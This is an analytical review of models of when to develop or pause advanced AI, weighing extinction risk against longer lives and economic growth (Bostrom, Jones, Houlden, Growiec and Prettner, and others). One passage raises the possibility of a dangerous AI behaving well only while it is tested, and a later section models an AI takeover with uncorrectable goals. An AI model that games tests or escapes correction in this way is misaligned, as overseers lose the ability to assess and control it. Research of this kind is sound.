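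Acceleration can be disastrous even when all the danger is state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example of dangerous technology outrunning protection. The hazard there is A/(1 + t)², so protection improves with the calendar, however fast A grows. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is

δ = (1 + t)^(k − 2)

The area is finite only if k is below 1, and then it equals 1/(1 − k). Survival was therefore possible with k at 0.5 but not with k at 1.5, where the hazard falls towards zero too slowly for the area to be finite.

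Acceleration raises risk here because the hazard at a given level of A is now higher on the faster path. With k at 0.5, the world takes 99 years to reach A = 10, and by then protection has cut the hazard by a factor of 10,000. With k at 1.5, it gets there in under four years, when protection has cut the hazard by a factor of only about 22. The faster world crosses that level about 65 times as quickly, but the hazard is 464 times higher, so its risk there is about seven times as high.

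Now suppose instead that protection comes from technology, so that the divisor is A² and the hazard is 1/A. The same growth paths then lead to the opposite conclusion.

| Growth of A | Chance of survival if safety follows the calendar | Chance of survival if safety follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 37% | 0% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 14% | 0% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | 0% | 14% |

Permanent stagnation guarantees catastrophe when the hazard depends only on technology, but it is the best of the three paths when safety depends on calendar time. Much of the disagreement between advocates of delay and advocates of acceleration comes down to which of these assumptions they make. Binder and McAleese assume that safety depends on calendar time, while the no-policy model ties it to technology.

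Some protections against AI risk clearly take calendar time, because legislators must pass laws, states must negotiate treaties, and new safety researchers need years of training. Others depend on better AI, because researchers can study a dangerous ability properly only once some system has it, and because AI may do part of the safety research itself. Carlsmith's plan to have AI do much of the safety research during a pause relies on both calendar time and better AI.

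Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their main result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, nevertheless cites their work under a headline that calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk". Spending more on AI alone would be a balanced acceleration only if AI sped up laws, treaties and protective technology as much as it sped up the dangers. If the dangers arrived sooner but the protections did not, the case would be closer to the counterexample.

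### The same accounting for an AI company

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this accounting to one leading AI company. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many other forecasters put the risk from AI far lower. In the model, half of the hazard comes from having the current system in the world, and half comes from advancing to stronger ones. The second half is proportional to speed, so its ζ is 1.

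If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down increases the probability of catastrophe. Extending the period to 30 months by cutting the share of computing power used to improve AI raises that probability from 75% to about 80%. Requiring the company to do its research with older models raises it to about 92%, because this slows progress most in the final stretch, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

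A pause can lower the risk even when nobody learns anything from it. If the company stops for the first 12 months while its computing power keeps growing, the probability falls to about 70%, because the company waits with a relatively safe system and then passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company is then waiting with a dangerous system. The benefit of the early pause also depends on ζ being 1. If haste made each advance more dangerous, the rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

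The results are very different if safety research works. Gan sets its productivity to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, so that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for improving AI moved to safety research, then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In this scenario, the rate at which safety knowledge builds up doesn't depend on how capable the AI systems are.

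Gan also tries a mixed case, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final systems. The best time to pause then moves from the beginning to about month 9 of the 18. Pausing then gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

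## The case from people now alive: move fast, then pause briefly

The cases for delay and for acceleration are both about lowering total risk. Bostrom instead asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people already alive. For them, an AI catastrophe is one of many ways to die, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most people. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who must decide whether and when to have it. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first.

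He takes the person-affecting view throughout and sets aside exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. He arrives at this advice through a series of models, starting with a very simple one.

### Now or never

Suppose that humanity must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

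(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

At a risk of 96%, launching AI gives people an average of 56 more years of life, compared with 40 if it is never launched. The 56-year average combines a 96% chance that everyone dies at once with a 4% chance that people live for another 1,400 years. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a 95% risk justifies an immediate launch only if safety research makes no progress. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is 15.5 years.

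The variable x is the probability that AI kills everyone, not the probability that a superintelligence has the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks a misaligned system might leave people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. He doesn't claim that the actual risk is near these levels.

The highest acceptable risk falls sharply if superintelligence does less for health. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

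### The best date

Once people can wait, the choice resembles the one in Binder's model. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expected years of life from a launch after t years are

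E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years that people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when launch risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the wait until then is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The best wait is zero if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. The table shows three cases with a starting risk of 50%. Its last column gives the best wait at a background hazard of 0.1% a year in Binder's model, which counts only humanity's survival.

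| Yearly fall in launch risk | Threshold for launching | Best wait for people now alive | Risk at launch | Best wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | 50% | 170 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years |

With progress of 10% a year, 21% of people die during the wait, but the chance that the launch goes well rises from 50% to 81%. A typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch therefore rises from 50% to 64%. With progress of 50% a year, that person's chance rises to 88%.

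In the 1% case, the threshold is above the starting risk, so launching at once is optimal in the model, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies. Waiting a year would reduce the launch risk by only half a percentage point. During that year 2.5% of people would die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch.

As in Binder's model, the best wait is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At a starting risk of 50%, waiting isn't worthwhile if launch risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. With constant progress from that starting point, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by around 7.5% a year.

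Long waits are best only if launching today would probably kill everyone and research is slow but still moving. At a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The table in the forum version of Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years, a mistake that a reader found by recomputing it.)

### Ordinary deaths in place of extinction

Since m₁ is so small, the threshold is close to m₀/(m₀ + r). This is Binder's threshold, h/(h + r), with the yearly chance of an ordinary death in place of the background hazard of extinction. A 2.5% death rate is 25 times as high as a 0.1% hazard, which is why the waits in the table differ so much. The best launch date can therefore shift by decades depending on whose interests count. If the background hazard were also 2.5% a year, the best date would be almost the same on the person-affecting and impersonal views.

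The death rate of 2.5% is probably too high for short waits, though. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.78% of the world's population dies each year, which is also close to Carlsmith's figure. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, even though most people now alive will die decades from now. If their death rate instead starts at 0.78% a year and climbs steadily as they age, by just enough to leave them an average of 40 more years of life, the best wait in the 10% case rises from 9.4 to about 13 years. In the 1% case, it rises from zero to about four and a half years.

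These waits are much shorter than 38 and 170 years, so the choice of whose interests count still explains most of the gap.

The best launch date depends less on the assumed 1,400 years of life after a successful launch than one might expect. In the 10% case, the best wait would be about 11 years if people could expect only 200 years after launch, and nearly 20 if they could expect only 60, because ordinary life before launch would then be worth almost as much as life after it.

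### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of the longer life from 35 times that of an ordinary life to less than twice, and lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%.

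Discounting can also lengthen the best wait. With a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate raises it from 9.4 to 11.3 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year, and from zero to 29 years if research removes 1%. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the discount rate is high. That holds when research removes at least 10% of the risk each year, but when it removes only 1%, his figures at the 3% rate range from 29 to 97 years for starting risks of 50% or more.

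Better lives after launch, by contrast, shorten the best wait. If life would be twice as good, then with the 3% discount rate the best wait is 6.7 years in the 10% case, and immediate launch is again best in the 1% case. This effect is limited because people who die in a failed launch never get to enjoy the better life. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, the best wait in the 10% case would still be about three and a half years.

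The effect of impatience depends on this difference in quality. If life after launch is longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait in the 10% case from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement.

In the models so far, a life 35 times as long is exactly 35 times as valuable, which would make people strangely willing to gamble. Bostrom therefore tries a standard formula for risk aversion, in which the value of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ) and a higher γ (gamma) means more caution. Studies of how people value length of life suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable. A person with this γ would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and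 dying at once, but would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were above about 60%.

When Bostrom combines this caution with the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the wait in the 10% case rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with a launch risk of 20.6%. In the 1% case, the wait is 4.4 years and the launch risk is about 48%. These changes are modest, but they depend on a γ that researchers estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans. Nobody knows whether people would value a thousand extra years in the same way.

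### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, and someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose in a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

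Bostrom argues that the case for haste is stronger if society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, because their lower life expectancy more than offsets their younger age.

If people who are badly off get extra weight, the best launch date depends on how we measure being badly off. Counting the years people have left favors the old and moves the date closer, while counting the years they have already lived favors the young and moves it further away. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

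Bostrom takes more seriously the view that a life is like a cup, which is full at about 70 years. On this view, people over 70 have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose decades they still need, so the best wait would be much longer. He replies that extra years seem worth little now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He adds that many old people value extra years highly even now. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds said they would give up at most a month.

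The prioritarian argument also depends on the poor and the sick receiving the new treatments. In the models, everyone who survives the launch gets them. Bostrom says his paper does not cover who would benefit most, but if access depended on wealth or nationality, the people with the strongest claim to an early launch might gain little from it.

### Building AGI quickly and pausing afterwards

Nobody can launch AGI today, and safety research may proceed at different rates before and after it exists. Bostrom expects access to the finished system to produce rapid safety progress, which then slows as researchers use up the easier ideas. He divides the time after AGI becomes available into four stages and gives each an illustrative rate of safety progress. The last column shows how these rates would change a launch risk of 50%.

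| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 20% (15%) |
| Slow progress | Unlimited | 2% | Falls slowly |

If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, and that risk fell by 5% a year in the third stage, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Waiting another year after that would reduce the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the starting risk were 5%, and 6.3 years if it were 80% or more.

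These pauses closely follow the stage lengths Bostrom assumed. He tries eight scenarios and seven levels of starting risk, and finds that some pause is best in 44 of the 56 combinations. In 32 of those, the best pause ends exactly when a stage does. If the fast stage lasted three years instead of one, many of the recommended pauses would probably be longer. The models therefore support pausing while safety research is going unusually well, but they can't show that the pause would last months rather than years.

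The advice to reach AGI quickly arises when the decision-maker can shorten the time before AGI exists. Suppose that AGI would normally take ten years, that safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then, and that launch risk is 50% today. Bostrom finds that the best course, if possible, would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. If developers took the full ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years, the launch risk would be about 16%.

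On the impersonal view, the fast path is worse. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, its total risk is about 26%, compared with 17% for the slow path. The fast path comes out ahead in Bostrom's model because 22% of people would die during the slow path's extra ten years, and the survivors would have to wait for a better life.

The model also assumes that the burst of progress would be as large if AGI arrived tomorrow as it would be if AGI arrived later. Researchers who had spent ten years developing their tools might learn far more from the finished system in its first few months. If so, rushing to AGI would make the burst smaller, in addition to losing the earlier research.

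The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If nearly finished AGI helped people make biological weapons and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If better medicine instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. In that case, a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% would lengthen it to almost 15 years.

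One reader objected that this deserved more than a side calculation, since biotechnology might extend lives without superintelligence. Others pointed to cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Replying to one of them, Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but he thought longevity research had been slow so far and few people would choose to be frozen.

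Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over rivals to pause, because such a pause needs no new controls and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that lead at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between rivals or government action. He lists many ways either could backfire.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's most elaborate model replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on test results, so that developers can use what they learn along the way. When AGI becomes available, its true launch risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The risk then falls through the four stages as before. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system whose current risk is 30% has a 30% chance of failing the test.

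The first test comes after about two months. By then each of the seven possible risks has fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40%. Passing the test makes the lower risks more likely and reduces the estimated risk to about 24%, while failing raises it to about 64%. After each result, developers compare the value of launching now with that of continuing to work and test, so they launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing.

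In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing raises expected value in every scenario, but by at most 3.6%, partly because the tests are infrequent and so weak that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would still pass four times out of five.

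Real tests could be less reliable than those in the model, where the chance of passing depends only on how dangerous the system is. A dangerous system that recognised a test could behave well until it was over and pass every time, and the rule would then speed up the launch of the systems it was meant to stop. Bostrom stresses that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

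### Objections to counting only existing people

In the models, a failed launch is bad only because it ends the lives of people who exist at the time. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed to see this from Bostrom, a philosopher known for his concern with future generations. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will conclude that AI should come quickly, while Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

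Bostrom did say something like this in reply to another critic, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. He wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. The paper also says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this is so only if future generations don't count. Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it doesn't affect the calculations.

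Oliver Habryka, another commenter, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If each of ten past generations had taken a 20% risk of extinction, the chance of humanity surviving to today would be about 11%. A defender of the view can reply that none of those generations had a real prospect of living for 1,400 years. Still, the example shows the consequences of giving no weight to people who don't yet exist.

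People now alive may also care about more than their own well-being. Häggström suspects, without survey evidence, that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. If he is even roughly right, Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion is much too small. A person would refuse a 20% risk of death in exchange for a life 35 times as long only if γ were about 0.94 or more, and the highest value Bostrom tries is 0.35.

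Bostrom considers how much people care about each other. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects the two roughly to cancel out. His argument covers only affection between people who already exist, and leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue after their own death and their hope of having descendants.

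People who care even modestly about future generations may want to wait much longer before launching. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and launch risk falls from 19% to about 6%. They can wait this much longer for a 10% loss because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date.

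Another way to include this concern is to give humanity's survival a value of its own. Suppose each person values it as highly as 1,400 years of their own life, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait increases from 9.4 to about 16 years. This is still well short of the 38 years that would be best if only humanity's survival counted.

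How much people care about the distant future is uncertain. Habryka pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on people alive today and leave large debts to later generations. Both points fit with people caring somewhat about future generations, and the reader's calculation suggests that this may be enough to justify years of extra delay.

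A failed launch could also be worse than death. One commenter worried that a small group might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, which Bostrom's models don't include. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Häggström's last objection is about consent. A surgeon normally asks the patient before operating, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss whether anybody should. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can work out what would benefit people without settling who should decide. This is true, but the models show why consent matters. At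 the same launch risk, a person with ten years left to live and a person with sixty would choose launch dates more than a decade apart, and a launch on any date would put both their lives at stake.

### Whether the best date would ever arrive

In the basic model, the recommended launch date stays the same as time passes. The formula sets the launch for when the risk falls to 18.6%, and that threshold doesn't change. If the recommended wait is 9.4 years today, then after five years the risk is down to 29.5% and the remaining wait is 4.4 years.

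The objection is stronger if safety research makes less progress than expected. Suppose the risk is still 50% after several years, but planners keep expecting it to fall by 10% a year. Each new calculation will then give a further wait of 9.4 years. If they instead lower their estimate to less than about 2.3% a year, the model's optimal choice is, alarmingly, to launch at once with a 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay.

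The launch date can also move because the population changes. In the version where death rates rise with age, people alive today would plan to launch after about 13 years. By then, some of the oldest would have died and many children would have been born. If the yearly death rate were still 0.78%, recalculating for everyone then alive would add about four years. Each later recalculation would add less, and the launch would happen after about 20 years in all.

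Bostrom describes two ways a society could postpone the launch forever. People often dread an immediate ordeal far more than a distant one, so a society might put off a frightening launch each time the date came, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to wait another minute before entering cold water. Even without this weakness of will, the launch might never happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to want to wait for decades, because their successors would have the same reasons to postpone it again. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body with wide control over the timing might keep delaying.

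## The economists' case: growth weighed against the chance of extinction

Bostrom weighs extinction against longer lives in his models, while economists have asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept to become richer. Someone who wanted only to minimise total risk would accept none, so the economists add up people's well-being instead, which lets them compare the value of growth with that of survival. In each of their models, a planner acting for everyone decides whether and how far to use AI.

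### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g while it runs, but also carries a constant chance δ of extinction each year. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption then grows from c₀ to c = c₀ exp(gT), and humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once and that consumption stays at its new level forever.

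Let u(c) be utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. The planner maximises

exp(−δT) × u(c₀ exp(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything multiplied by what people would lose. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The planner should therefore keep going as long as

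v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the United States. People's willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ.

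Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and tries values of 1% and 2% for the yearly risk δ, which he calls "completely made up". At 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

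### Why the curvature of utility decides the answer

Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. Bostrom used the same letter for extra years of life. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. A higher γ makes the utility curve flatten sooner. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%, with today's consumption set to 1 and each curve fitted to a value of life of 6.

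| γ | Utility | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Utility today is 6 on all three curves. On the logarithmic curve, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts it to 10. With a two-thirds chance of survival, expected utility is 6.7, so the gamble is better than staying at 6. When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The same gamble then has an expected utility of only 4.7, and even infinite wealth could not make up for an extinction risk above one in seven.

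With logarithmic utility, the planner also accepts more total risk as AI becomes safer, because the planner always considers further growth worth a small added risk. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the best running time grows from 40 years to 140, and the chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. With γ at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

The answer also differs between rich and poor. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, everyone would want to stop once their own consumption reached 1.57 times today's American average. Someone who now consumes half the average would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average would never turn it on.

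### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model by Jones, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. "Infinite consumption" stands for an economic singularity, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption has no limit.

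| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is worth at most a 7.1% risk of extinction, half the one-in-seven limit, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity".

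Better health increases the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't run into the ceiling on utility. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as existential risk. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, a planner with γ at 2 would accept a risk of about 26%. Raising growth to 10% as well would increase the acceptable risk by only three percentage points.

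Jones then has the planner care more about the distant future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but rises from 30% to 91% if it halves the death rate. The second result seems to contradict Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that concern for future generations favours caution. It arises because Jones's planner cannot postpone the decision. Refusing AI permanently leaves the death rate at its old level and, since the birth rate is fixed, population growth lower. If medicine or a safer AI could achieve the same gains later, the case for accepting a 91% risk would no longer hold.

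Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can, and then apply his calculations to the remaining risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. If it is worse, the acceptable risk is lower than his tables show.

### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden changes two of Jones's assumptions. In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing once the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look like a large loss. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. In the most affected case, with nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the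 planner no longer uses AI at all.

Houlden also models a pause before deployment, during which safety research lowers the yearly risk. He first considers a six-month pause that cuts the risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI raises growth to 30%. The pause increases expected well-being, by up to 3.27%, only when the benefit of extra consumption diminishes slowly and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the pause slightly lowers expected well-being because it delays the growth.

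Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. The table in his post again favours no pause in many cases, even when the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting, but it understates the case for pausing. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that his code had searched for the best choice only near its starting point and so had missed cases in which a substantial pause was best. He did not replace the table.

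The option to pause can make a large difference. Suppose that γ is 2, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10%. Under the post's other assumptions, the best plan is to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for six, at a total risk of 1.5%. A planner who had to start at once would do best to run it for about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2.4%. The pause leaves people safer and eventually several times richer.

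### A planner who would almost never build it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They define transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that a growth explosion requires such machines to take over the main decisions, because slow human judgement would otherwise limit growth. In their model, the largest economic gains therefore require a loss of human control.

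Catastrophe can follow a takeover in two ways. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, or it may start with good goals and later fail to correct them. A system that can correct its goals as circumstances change is called corrigible. If p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong, and p₄ that it is not corrigible, then

probability of catastrophe = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

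With all four at one half, this comes to about 19%. The second term covers delayed disasters, which Jones leaves out. An AI might pursue too narrow a measure of human consumption and neglect something like fresh water once it had the technology to do so. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they became lethal, or people might come to depend on a system that later stopped working.

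Growiec and Prettner then ask what risks a planner would accept to get growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. They discount the future at 3% a year and regard a γ of 1.5 as realistic. The first three columns of results below are theirs. The last column keeps γ at 1.5 but uses Jones's value of life.

| Danger | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 1.5, with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction: earliest acceptable date | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years | 63 years |
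| Extinction at takeover: highest acceptable chance | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | 16% |
| Extinction 50 years later: highest acceptable chance | any | 1.2% | none | 68% |

If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, their planner with γ = 1.5 never builds the AI. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

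As the last column shows, risk aversion aside, this conclusion depends heavily on how far people's consumption today exceeds the level at which life is barely worth living. Their figures imply a ratio of 47,000, apparently because they measure consumption in dollars a year and set the minimum at one dollar. With γ at 1.5, people then already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000.

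With Jones's value of life, the highest acceptable risk at takeover rises from 0.28% to 16% when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when γ is 2. A planner would still refuse a launch at the 50% risk that McAleese guessed for 2022, but might accept one at a few per cent. These figures leave out health benefits, which Growiec and Prettner agree would strengthen the case for building AI.

They also calculate how much the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10% chance of extinction at takeover is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. An economy growing at 30% a year would make up that loss in about seven years. They infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The calculation gives the value of removing the risk, but not how much risk a given amount of research would remove.

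### Waiting to learn whether the danger is real

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms short of extinction, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In their model, many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, so they go on causing damage. For example, a school system that relies on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after finding that they harm learning.

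A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

(chance that the disaster comes this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (value of everything lost afterwards)

Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's belief that the technology is disastrous. In the paper's example, that belief starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. The belief falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and to speed up adoption as confidence in its safety grows.

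The example assumes that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, no sector should switch for about 18 years, and all will have switched after about 40. If it improves by 3.8%, the first sectors should switch after nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

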